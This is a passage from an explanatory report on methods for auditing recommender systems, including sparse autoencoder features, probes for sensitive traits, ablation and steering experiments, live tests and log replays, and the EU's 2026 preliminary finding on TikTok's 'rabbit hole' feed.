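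For 73 of the 75 types (97%), the dictionary contained a feature that pointed in roughly the right direction, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees or less. A match this close is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space of 256 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Among older methods, independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, recovered 59% of the types, and a method based on clustering recovered 52%.

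The features described individual people less well. The typical feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.28 with the type it matched best. Much of the problem was splitting, where one type is spread across several features. If three features each respond to some of the dog lovers, an auditor who relies on one of them will undercount dog lovers. When the researchers merged features that pointed in similar directions, the typical correlation rose to 0.54. They could confirm that merging helped because they knew people's true types, which an auditor at a platform would not know.

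The test also favours the method in some ways. The language model generated the purchases to fit the kind of mixture the theory assumes, and the researchers shuffled each history because the theory doesn't account for order. Each type applied to about one shopper in twenty on average, so the test can't show how well an SAE works on rare behaviour.

### Dictionaries made of random directions

The most troubling evidence against SAEs comes from language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. In the first, the feature directions were random and never changed. In the second, they could move only slightly from a random start. In the third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely decided what activated each feature. All three should have failed the usual tests if those tests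 measured whether an SAE had discovered real concepts.

They scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's behaviour. A dictionary for the smaller of the two language models had 73,728 directions, 32 for every number in the activations. With that many directions, small adjustments to random ones may be enough to reproduce the activations well and produce features that people find meaningful.

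Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, which was much harsher than the one with imaginary shoppers. They built artificial activations, each with 100 numbers, from 3,200 true features. The most common feature appeared in about one case in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as respectable, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth found 43%, and almost all the features that the four types found were common ones.

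In reply, Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the strongest of the random versions on their imaginary shoppers. It performed about as well as the trained SAE only when they shortened the embeddings to a few numbers, far fewer than the features in the dictionary. With longer embeddings, the trained SAE did better. Their dictionaries for real data have four features per embedding number, and they left the random version out of those experiments, arguing that the problem does not arise at that ratio.

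This is a fair defence of their own dictionaries, but it doesn't cover everyone else's:

| Study | Data | Numbers per embedding or activation | Features | Features per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Films, songs | 64 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Wang and colleagues | Groceries, films, songs, local businesses | 64 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Kozaczuk and colleagues | Purchases | 128 | 512 | 4 |
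| Kozaczuk and colleagues | Films | 256 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Fashion | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Arviv and colleagues | Films | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Arviv and colleagues | Music | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |

Klenitskiy and colleagues used the same ratio of features to activations as the language-model dictionaries that random directions could match. They compared their features with the original activations, but the best of 2,048 candidates will tend to beat the best of 64 even if the candidates are individually no better. A random dictionary of 2,048 directions would have been a better baseline. The high correlation for horror is probably not an accident, since no single activation came near it, but how much of the average gain came from training is unknown.

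An auditor can train a partly random dictionary alongside the real one and report both results. Korznikov and colleagues needed only about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each of theirs. If the random dictionary produces an equally convincing "dieting" feature, the auditor should not base a finding on the feature from the real one.

### A missing feature does not prove a missing concept

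If an auditor trains a dictionary on a ranking model, reads every label and finds nothing about self-harm, the platform would be wrong to cite this as evidence that its model does not recognise the subject. The experiments with films show why.

The neural recommender with no feature for action films did have one for action films of the 1990s, and 98% of the top 50 films for that feature had the right tag. The recommender had learned about action films, but the dictionary had split them by period. Klenitskiy and colleagues provide more general evidence that a dictionary can miss some of the information in a model. They trained probes on the same activations as their SAE, but with genre labels, and the probes reached an average correlation of 0.7, compared with 0.44 for the best SAE features.

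A feature dictionary is most likely to miss rare concepts. If a pattern occurs in one history in ten thousand, it hardly affects the average reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it. Most of the harms that worry regulators are rare in this sense. An auditor could train the dictionary on a sample that contains many more histories of vulnerable users than a random sample would, but would first need some other way to identify those users.

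A concept can also be lost because the SAE's copy of the activations is imperfect. At the setting Klenitskiy and colleagues preferred, the copy reproduced 96% of the variation in the activations. When they ran the recommender on it, the film the user watched next was among the top ten suggestions 17.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the original. But this very good copy needed about 102 active features at a time to replace 64 numbers, so it was not a short description. A stricter penalty reduced the number of active features to about 9, but the copy then reproduced 68% of the variation, and the recommender lost about a tenth of its correct suggestions.

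RecSAE's accuracy losses vary more. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy as "largely stable" after reconstruction. The loss was mostly modest on groceries and films, with no loss in one case, but on music all four recommenders lost between 21% and 24% of their score on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) inserted SAEs into another family of recommenders and found that some designs withstand the substitution better than others. They call the earlier conclusions about RecSAE over-optimistic. When accuracy falls by nearly a quarter, the dictionary is missing something the recommender relies on, and an auditor cannot tell from the dictionary what it is.

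Chance also affects the results. Klenitskiy and colleagues noticed that their average correlation fluctuated between training runs, so they averaged five runs whenever they compared settings. An auditor who fails to find a feature after training a single dictionary might find it in another run.

If a feature responds to dieting videos, passes a test on difficult cases and beats a random dictionary, the auditor still has good evidence that the model distinguishes such videos from others. But the lack of such a feature in the dictionary doesn't show that the model hasn't learned to distinguish them.

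### From film genres to a video feed

The films in these experiments are an especially easy test case. MovieLens 1M, which three of the teams used, has around 6,000 users and fewer than 4,000 films, each with a title, a year and agreed genres. A large video platform receives new clips every minute. Many have no useful description and most are forgotten within days, so a dictionary trained in March might cover little of what teenagers watch in June.

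The recommenders also differ. X's ranker is trained on blocks, mutes and reports as well as likes, and Kozaczuk and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested their approach on data with explicit negative feedback. In X's retrieval system, unrelated posts can share positions in the embedding table, so a feature trained on the raw table could respond to a set of unrelated posts only because their IDs collided. An auditor would do better to study what the network computes after it combines those entries.

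Size alone may not be the obstacle to using SAEs in recommenders. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites an online test that used SAE-based embeddings for compression in a production recommender with on the order of 100 million items. The test shows that a company can run such embeddings at scale, but not whether anyone could read the features.

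The larger problem is that harms are harder to define and label than genres. Millions of people roughly agree on which films count as horror. Whether a video encourages self-harm or helps people recover depends on its message, which no tag records. If the same people watch both kinds of video, a model that learns only from viewing records will probably place them close together, and then no dictionary could separate them. That would be useful to know, because the platform would have to rely on another part of its system to tell them apart.

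Many of the harms also develop over time. The worry about a teenager watching dieting videos is that each week's feed leads to a worse one. Kozaczuk and colleagues studied snapshots of user embeddings, and they say their search method can't handle queries such as "viewers who moved from one interest to another". An auditor could compare snapshots from successive weeks, but nobody has shown that a feature keeps its meaning after the platform retrains its model.

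### Searching for people by trait

A feature dictionary with good labels can also be used to find people who fit a description. Kozaczuk and colleagues demonstrate this on purchase histories donated by 5,027 Americans who also answered a survey. Someone types a description of the people they want, a language model picks the relevant features, and the system ranks everyone by how strongly their history activates those features. The researchers searched for people who had recently become parents or moved house, neither of which the embeddings recorded. On average, the people at the top of the rankings were 5.3 times as likely as the whole sample to have reported the event. Film histories were less revealing, but people at the top of the rankings for an age group, gender or occupation were still about twice as likely as the whole sample to belong to that group.

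The researchers acknowledge the danger that anyone with the embeddings and a few example histories could easily search for sensitive traits in plain language. The problem is acute for an audit of harm to minors, because an advertiser or a blackmailer could find distressed teenagers with the same search the auditor uses. A platform could reasonably refuse to let such a dictionary leave its premises, but an auditor could still use it in the platform's own test environment. The auditor could then report how many users activate a feature and what the model recommends to them, without listing who they are.

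Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that naming a sensitive direction also makes it possible to remove that direction. A platform that found a feature for illness or pregnancy in its user embeddings could try to delete it, and an auditor could then check whether the information was gone. The experiments with film genres show that the auditor could not determine this by looking for the feature in a new dictionary.

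## Probes and ablations: what a model encodes and what it uses

An auditor can check whether a platform has removed a trait such as pregnancy from its user embeddings by training a probe to predict the trait from them. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings still contain the information, but the recommender may not use it. To find out whether it does, the auditor has to alter that information in the embeddings and see whether the recommendations change.

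### Training a probe

Suppose the question is whether a video platform's user embeddings reveal who is under 18. The auditor would:

1. Collect the embeddings of 10,000 users of known age, half of them minors.
2. Set aside 2,000 of these users for testing.
3. Train a linear classifier on the other 8,000.
4. Count how often the classifier is right about the 2,000 it has not seen.

The classifier multiplies each number in a user's embedding by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability:

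P(minor) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, and the probe predicts "minor" for any user whose embedding lies far enough along it.

The accuracy on unseen users means little without a baseline. In this balanced sample, guessing would be right 50% of the time, but in a sample with 90% adults, a probe that always predicted "adult" would be right 90% of the time. Many researchers therefore report the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen minor than to a randomly chosen adult. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, whatever the mix of minors and adults.

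A flexible probe may also learn patterns that have little to do with age. A control task tests for this with made-up labels. The auditor could randomly assign each channel to group A or B, then label every user by the group of their most-watched channel. If the probe predicts these labels about as well as it predicts age, its success on age may only show that the embeddings record which channels people watch and that the probe can memorise a list of channels. If it does much better on age, the embeddings probably arrange people by age or by something close to it.

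### Traits that probes have recovered

*Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (Beattie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study by Spotify staff, is probably the closest published work to an inspection of a working platform. The researchers trained a production-level model that picks candidate podcasts for each user, once with users' gender among its inputs and once without. They then trained linear probes to predict gender from the embeddings of American users, half of them women. With gender as an input, the probe was almost always right. Without it, the probe was still right about 83% of the time.

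The podcasts' embeddings were just as revealing. A classifier given only the average embedding of three podcasts from a person's listening history predicted their gender with 83% accuracy, whether or not the recommender had used gender in training. *LEGO* (2025), a paper on removing traits from recommenders, explains why a platform can't solve this by deleting data. The recommender infers the trait from behaviour, so the training data has no entry to delete, and even retraining from scratch will not remove the trait.

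Other teams have probed quite different systems:

| Study | Recommender | Trait | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beattie and colleagues | Podcasts, gender as an input | Gender | 99.3% accuracy | 50% |
| Beattie and colleagues | Podcasts, gender removed | Gender | About 83% accuracy | 50% |
| Hua and colleagues | Films | Gender | 74.7% AUC | 50% |
| Hua and colleagues | Films | Age | 67.4% AUC | 50% |
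| Hua and colleagues | Insurance | Gender | 50.1% AUC | 50% |
| Hua and colleagues | Insurance | Marital status | 76.4% AUC | 50% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Accounts to follow on X | Left–right position | 0.887 correlation | 0 |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Accounts to follow on X | Age | 0.562 correlation | 0 |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Accounts to follow on X | Gender | 0.384 correlation | 0 |

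In *UP5*, Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023) examined a recommender built on a language model. When they asked it in words for a user's gender or age, its answers were no better than guesses. A classifier trained on its internal embeddings did much better on the film data. A platform that only questioned its model could therefore wrongly conclude that the model held no such information. However, the classifier was a seven-layer network, so its success doesn't show that the traits lie along simple directions in the embeddings. The paper's results on insurance data also suggest that what a recommender learns about people depends on what it recommends.

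The X study, *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026), is the most relevant to systemic risk and was done without X's help. The researchers recruited 682 volunteers in France to install a browser extension. Between January 2023 and May 2024, it recorded 2.5 million of X's suggestions of accounts to follow. X had published the general design of this recommender, which compares 256-number embeddings by dot product, but not the embeddings. The researchers therefore searched for the set of embeddings that best explained which accounts X had suggested to whom. They then looked for the direction in that space that best matched each trait.

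The match with left–right position is too strong to be a product of overfitting. Fitting 256 weights to random labels for the 8,249 people whose political position the researchers had would give a correlation of only about 0.18. The result still calls for caution because the embeddings are a reconstruction, which predicted X's suggestions only moderately well, with an AUC of 70% on suggestions not used to build it. The political labels came from another team's analysis of which politicians people follow, and X's recommender also learns from whom people follow, so some of the agreement may come from this shared behaviour. Software guessed the age and gender labels from profile pictures and text, and errors in those labels would make their correlations look weaker than they are.

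A single left–right direction can also oversimplify people's views. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of X's Community Notes, draws on research on parliaments to point out that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension describes the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues.

This could have happened without anyone at X intending it. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, trained their own recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. Even with elementary recommendation methods, it arranged users from the political left to the right.

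### Inferring traits from recommendation lists alone

An auditor has less reason to demand a recommender's embeddings if the recommendations alone reveal the same traits. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) predicted the gender of MovieLens users from lists of 20 recommended films per person. Their best standard classifier was 71.0% accurate with only the film titles and 73.8% accurate when it also had the recommender's embeddings of those films. On music data, the figures were 56.8% and 61.6%.

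The embeddings helped a little, but the film results are weaker than they look. About 72% of the people in this MovieLens dataset are men, so a classifier that always predicted "male" would have done better than the one that used lists alone. The comparison also covers only the embeddings of recommended films, and a user's own embedding might reveal more.

In *Gender In Gender Out*, Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) dealt with the imbalance by using a score that weights each group equally and comparing it with the score from always guessing the most common group. Given lists of 50 films or musicians, their classifier beat that baseline for every trait they tried, including age, occupation and location. They call the signal weak but consistent. An auditor can therefore use lists alone to show that a feed differs by age or gender, but not to measure how much the model could reveal about any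 one person.

### Where the labels come from

To build a probe, an auditor needs data on people whose traits are already known. To show that a platform has inferred its users' illnesses, for example, the auditor would first have to find out who is ill. For the traits that matter most, this information is legally sensitive, and the GDPR forbids processing data about health or political opinions without explicit consent, with a few exceptions.

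Companies are better placed, since they may already hold some of the labels. Beattie and colleagues observe that usually only people inside a company can study bias by users' gender, and that companies don't always publish what they find. Platforms' records can also be wrong or incomplete, because some teenagers give a false date of birth and no platform asks its users to label themselves as distressed.

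Volunteers who consent are the cleanest source, and an auditor may not need very many. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, cites earlier work that inferred gender from film ratings after only a small set of users had disclosed theirs. If a probe classifies 83% of 200 test users correctly, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which easily rules out guessing. As with data donation, volunteers may differ from other users. For a rare condition, the auditor might have to survey thousands of people to find 200 who have it.

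Using software to guess the labels avoids the survey. But if the software classifies people as distressed because they listen to sad music at night, a probe trained on those labels may find only people who do that, whether or not they are distressed. Guessed labels about health or politics may well count as sensitive data too.

### Why encoding a trait does not show that the ranking uses it

Suppose the third number in every user embedding is 1 for minors and 0 for adults. A probe would identify minors perfectly. But if the third number in every video embedding is 0, the third term of the dot product is always 0, and age makes no difference to any score. If dieting videos have 0.3 there instead, their scores rise by 0.3 for minors and stay the same for adults. The user embeddings are identical in the two cases, so no probe of them could distinguish a recommender that steers dieting videos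 towards minors from one that ignores age.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of concluding from a failed linear probe that the model doesn't encode age. The model may store age in a nonlinear form that its later layers can still use.

Even when a trait's direction affects the ranking, the trait itself may not be responsible. Teenagers watch different things from their parents, so a direction that predicts age will also reflect a taste for certain musicians and jokes. If an auditor removed that direction and saw fewer dieting videos, the reason might be that the model had lost information about who is young or about who likes fitness influencers.

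Under data protection law, what a model encodes may matter even if the model doesn't use it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that their result blurs the line between deliberately profiling people's politics and doing so as a by-product of learning what they click on. Article 34 of the DSA requires an assessment of how a recommender's design influences a risk, which evidence of encoding alone cannot establish.

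### Ablation, patching and steering

To test for use, an experimenter changes an internal value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Let x be a user's embedding or a set of activations, d_j the direction of feature j, and z_j that feature's present value. Setting the feature to a new value c gives:

x′ = x + (c − z_j) d_j

In an ablation, c is usually zero or the average across users. In activation patching, c comes from running the model on a different input. In steering, the experimenter chooses c freely.

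For example, if a user is at (0.6, 0.8) and the "dieting" direction is (0, 1), the feature's value is 0.8. Setting it to 0.2 moves the user to (0.6, 0.2). The score of a dieting video at (0.1, 0.9) then falls from 0.78 to 0.24. The score of a cooking video at (0.9, 0.2) falls only from 0.70 to 0.58, so it now ranks above the dieting video.

What matters to an auditor is the total change in what people see. If L_i is the list recommended to user i before the change, L_i′ is the list afterwards, and h is the share of dieting videos in a list, the difference in exposure across N users is:

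ΔE = (1/N) × Σ over users [h(L_i′) − h(L_i)]

If 1,000 teenagers each receive a list of 20 videos, and the average number of dieting videos per list falls from three to one, ΔE is 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, a drop of 10 percentage points.

Patching can show where in a network a difference arises. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, describe the procedure for models that make decisions about people. Applied to a video ranker, it would involve three runs:

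1. The auditor runs the model on the history of a user who plays sad songs late at night. It predicts, say, a 12% chance that the user will watch a self-harm video to the end.
2. The auditor replaces the sad songs with cheerful ones and runs it again. The prediction is now 4%.
3. The auditor returns to the first history but copies in one layer's activations from the second run. If the prediction falls to 6%, that layer accounts for 6 of the 8 points of difference.

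The answer depends on how the auditor builds the second history. Anderson and colleagues changed a person's recorded sex or a similar trait, both on its own and with a language model adjusting whatever else would plausibly depend on it. Auditors of feeds face a similar choice. If they change only the age attached to a 14-year-old's viewing history to 40, the result doesn't describe any ordinary 40-year-old, but if they rewrite the whole history, many things change besides age.

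### Steering a film recommender

Klenitskiy and colleagues tested whether the genre features in their dictionaries affected recommendations. They ran a user's history through the first part of the model, used the SAE to break the activations into features, set one genre's feature to a chosen value, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the model on them. They did this for five genres, with values from −10 to 10, and measured each genre's average share of users' top ten recommended films.

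For every genre, the share rose steadily with the feature's value, from almost nothing to very high. One user's list consisted mainly of action films and thrillers. Setting the science-fiction feature to 2 added several science-fiction films. At 5, every film was science fiction, but many were also action films or thrillers, so the list still reflected the user's other tastes. For another user, whose list was all science fiction, setting the feature to 0 removed some of those films and setting it to −2 removed them all.

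Raising one genre's feature also changed recommendations of other genres. Raising the children's feature reduced drama, thrillers and crime, and raising the fantasy feature increased adventure films. Only the western feature increased just one genre. A platform that suppresses a "self-harm" feature should therefore check how this affects videos about recovery.

The recommendations got worse as the changes grew. Changes between −2 and 2 mostly reduced ranking accuracy and the variety of films recommended across all users by less than 10%. Changes beyond 5 in either direction could cause large losses. Strong suppression did damage because the model recommended films from unrelated genres instead, which users didn't want.

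Klenitskiy and colleagues also steered the model along directions from linear probes. The probe directions had about the same effect as the dictionary features, though they worked better for children's films and worse for westerns. An auditor who already has labels may therefore not need a feature dictionary to run this kind of test.

### A much smaller effect in fashion

Alfasi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the six features in their Amazon fashion dictionary that responded to women's clothing and shoes. They multiplied the value of each by a factor α:

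z_i′ = α z_i for the six features, and z_i′ = z_i for the other 44

They then compared the top 50 recommendations for 50 randomly chosen users.

| | Women's products | Men's products | Products shared with the original list | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 1) | 53% | 31% | 100% | 0 |
| Amplified (α = 1.5) | 54% | 30% | 97% | 1.1 places |
| Suppressed (α = 0.5) | 52% | 32% | 97% | 1.2 places |

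The shares moved in the expected directions, and moved further with much larger factors, up to 16. Suppression made bras, lingerie and flat shoes less common and jeans and sportswear more common. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the features causally shape the recommendations.

The effect is tiny, though, since one percentage point of a 50-product list is half a product. The researchers also didn't test whether scaling six unrelated features would have moved the shares by a similar amount. They trained the dictionary on product embeddings but applied the change to user embeddings, which it may describe less well. They judged quality by the stability and diversity of the lists, not by whether customers would have wanted the products. An auditor who found that halving a platform's "gender" features barely altered its recommendations couldn't yet conclude that gender hardly mattered, because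 the rest of the embedding may contain the same information.

### How internal experiments mislead

Changing a model's internal values can push it into a state that no real user would produce. The features in Klenitskiy and colleagues' dictionaries can't be negative, so no viewing history could produce a value of −2, and 5 is higher than in most of the real data. The model's response to such values may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

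*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that a standard ablation, which sets part of a language model to zero or to its average, removes a different amount of information for each input. In a recommender, setting an age feature to its average might barely change how the model represents a typical adult but greatly change how it represents a 14-year-old. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually. Most of the other components they studied responded in proportion within the signal's natural range, but the response levelled off beyond it. An auditor could likewise restrict changes to values that occur among real users and report how the recommender responds across that range.

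Other parts of a model may also compensate for whatever the experimenter removes. Researchers have often seen this in language models and interpreted it as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that some components were already opposing the main signal and their opposition weakens when the signal does. They found that 52 of the 68 components that clearly responded were of this kind. An ablation can therefore make the removed part look less important than it was.

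A model may also store the same information in several places. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found features in GPT-2, a small language model, that responded very selectively to particular names. After he removed 15 of them at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the test sentences. The most selective features tended to have the least effect. Nobody seems to have tested recommenders for compensation in the same way, but the Spotify study suggests they could have a similar problem. Beattie and colleagues calculated the "gender direction" by several methods, and for the model trained without gender, the cosine similarity between the usable directions ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. If a platform deleted one of these directions, a probe might recover gender from another.

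The result also depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of language models, cites a warning that patching shows a causal contribution under a particular setup and does not fully explain a model. In the fashion experiment, a 97% overlap could mean that every user's list changed by one or two products, or that one or two of the 50 users got completely new lists. The difference matters to an auditor concerned with a small number of vulnerable teenagers, because an ablation could lower average exposure to dieting videos without changing it for the most exposed 1%.

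### Switching off parts of the whole system

An auditor can also ablate the platform's system from outside the neural network. This requires no knowledge of activations or features, only a part that engineers can switch off:

| Part switched off | What users would see instead | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | A chronological feed or one not based on profiling | How much exposure comes from tailoring the feed to each user? |
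| One source of candidates | A feed without, for example, posts from accounts they don't follow | Does the exposure come from outside the user's own network? |
| One ranking weight | A feed in which, for example, predicted replies earn nothing | Does rewarding that reaction promote the harmful posts? |

The platform can make such a change in a live experiment, or A/B test. The feed experiments of 2023 and 2024 on X relied on a few thousand recruits, but a platform can enrol far more people and does not depend on volunteers. The larger sample helps it detect changes in rare harms. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 teenagers receive more than 40 dieting videos a week, and that removing one candidate source cuts this to 1.5 in 1,000. With 10,000 teenagers in each group, the platform would expect 20 cases against 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each group, which is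 more than any outside researcher could recruit, it would expect 200 against 150, about 2.7 standard errors apart.

Live experiments also have flaws. If the platform keeps training one model on everyone's behaviour, clicks from people with the ordinary feed will influence what people with the altered feed see, and the difference between the two groups will shrink. Some tests are also too risky to run on real people, such as showing 100,000 teenagers more self-harm videos to measure the effect. Spotify's team kept its work on gender away from live users because the work was sensitive.

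Replaying logs avoids exposing anyone to an experimental feed. The platform takes a past request, recalculates the list without one part of the system, and compares the result with what the user saw. Testing a ranking weight is easy if the platform stored the predicted probabilities, because it only has to add them up again with a different weight and re-sort the posts. Testing a candidate source also requires a record of the posts that just missed the cut, since some of them would move up to fill the gaps.

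Outsiders can do a rough version of this. Ramaciotti (2024) describes an audit of Twitter in which 2,258 volunteers donated 17 million recommendations. The researchers collected posts by the accounts these people followed and compared the recommended feed with one that showed the newest posts first. They could measure which posts from followed accounts Twitter had amplified, but they couldn't assess what it brought in from other accounts.

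A replay also can't show how people would have reacted to a feed they never saw. It may be accurate for the first screen, but the user's clicks there would have changed the second. This is a serious weakness when studying harm that builds up over weeks, and a live experiment is much better for that.

Comparing the same platform before and after a change is easier still, but less reliable. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) mentions a study that compared Twitter's social networks before and after the platform began suggesting accounts to follow. Anything else that changed on Twitter in those years could have affected the result.

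Platforms can also retrain a model without one of its inputs. Slokom and colleagues did this with a film recommender. On the larger of their two film datasets, the version trained with users' gender recommended 1,703 different films, while the version trained without it recommended 1,988 and was slightly more accurate. On the smaller dataset, including gender improved accuracy but again reduced variety. This test can show whether a platform needs a sensitive input.

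### Do regulators need internal experiments?

A sceptic could reasonably say that regulators should ask for live tests of the whole system instead of inspecting the model's internals. The DSA covers the effects of a service's design on people. A live experiment measures those effects directly, after all filters and ranking rules have been applied, and gives the result in units a court can understand, such as the number of teenagers who saw too many dieting videos. The auditor doesn't have to interpret features, and if another component compensates for the part removed, the experiment correctly shows that removing that part doesn't help. Platforms routinely run such tests, and vetted researchers may request the results. An internal experiment usually ends with a changed prediction, and someone still has to show that the change affects what people see.

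This argument is strong, and it is probably right for questions such as whether the reply weight promotes harmful posts. But a trait that the model has inferred has no separate setting that anyone can turn off. Turning off all personalisation would stop a feed from responding to distress, but also from responding to everything else about the user, such as an interest in football. The result couldn't show whether the feed had been reacting to signs of distress or to earlier self-harm videos, and the two would need different remedies.

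Internal methods could also explain why withholding an input has no effect. Suppose a platform stops giving users' stated ages to its ranker, and a live experiment finds that teenagers receive just as many dieting videos as before. The ranker may never have relied on age, or it may now infer age from behaviour, as the podcast model did with gender. If a probe still recovers age, and ablating the probe's direction reduces the dieting videos in replayed requests, the second explanation becomes much more likely. The platform could then remove that direction for a random group of users and measure what they see.

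Bouchaud and Ramaciotti have tried the offline half of this approach. They limited the political information in their reconstruction of X's recommender and measured how the relevance and diversity of its suggestions changed. They consider this a possible way to comply with privacy law while keeping the suggestions relevant, but only X could test it on the real system.

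## One risk examined by every method: repeated harmful content on TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends, which can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The case is useful for comparing audit methods because it concerns a single feed and an effect that an auditor can count.

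### The Commission's case and TikTok's reply

The Commission found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed how its recommender may lead users into rabbit holes (Article 34) nor taken effective measures against them (Article 35). According to the Commission's reasons, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), measures meant to diversify the feed don't reduce repetition enough, and the "not interested" button may achieve little because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, test the algorithm regularly, and make user controls easier to find. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* ("EU Commission discovers the rabbit hole at TikTok"), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie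 (2026), a German digital rights group, notes that the Commission did not specify these tests. The group suggests an independent audit with openly documented results.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials explained some of their evidence to journalists. The officials chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned with repetition. They obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped them assess roughly 20,000 videos. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

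That remark is the most direct evidence so far that a regulator can build a case against a recommender without inspecting its model. Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is, because the case is unfinished and the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they "distort our platform's architecture" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Its statement did not identify any specific errors. If TikTok denies, for example, that viewing time outweighs the "not interested" button, the dispute will be about how the system works, and the Commission may then want the ranking weights or the model after all.

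The Commission had already made a preliminary finding against TikTok in February over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it made a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

### TikTok's own assessment

TikTok itself identified this problem, which it calls "Concentrated Content", in its 2025 risk report. It acknowledges there that repeated viewing may harm people's well-being even if every video complies with its rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) analyses the report.

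TikTok rated Concentrated Content as part of a broader class, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes spending too long on the app and comparing oneself with others. It gave the whole class one set of ratings: medium-high severity, "likely" probability, and "medium" remaining risk after safeguards. A reader therefore can't tell whether the safeguards reduced repetition or only screen time, or whether the remaining risk is the same for a 14-year-old as for an adult.

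TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is "dispersion", which avoids recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists borderline extreme dieting and narratives about mental health among these themes. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so nobody outside the company can check whether it met its own standard.

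The evidence for the "medium" rating instead concerns video removals and user filters. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, after user reports, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion acts on videos that TikTok permits, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how their feeds changed.

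ECNL (2026), a civil-society organisation, found that TikTok also rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights "medium" without explaining the underlying assessment.

### Measuring a rabbit hole

TikTok could have reported how strongly the feed responds to engagement with a theme. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that the next recommended video is on a theme after the user has engaged with *k* videos on it:

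pₖ = P(next video is on the theme | k engagements with the theme)

The repetition effect is the increase over the feed of someone who has not engaged with the theme at all:

Rₖ = pₖ − p₀

An auditor has to decide what belongs to the theme, what counts as engagement (watching to the end, say, or liking) and how far back to count. Suppose the theme is sadness and isolation, and *k* counts engagements among the last 100 videos. The percentages in this worked example are invented:

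| Engagements with the theme (k) | Chance that the next video is on the theme (pₖ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 30% |

Here R₂₀ is 28 percentage points. An auditor should also report how many such videos come in a row, because one measure can fall without the other. For example, a rule that forbids two sad videos in a row would prevent long runs but could still leave 30% of the feed on the theme. If the platform reported only runs, the rule would look effective.

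### Estimating the effect with test accounts

With test accounts, the auditor can set *k* directly. The auditor could create 800 similar accounts, have half engage with 20 sad videos and half with 20 videos on neutral subjects, and record the next recommendation each receives. If 120 of the 400 accounts in the first group received a sad video, the estimate of p₂₀ would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Apps often load several videos in advance, so the auditor would have to record the first video that the app requested after the last engagement.

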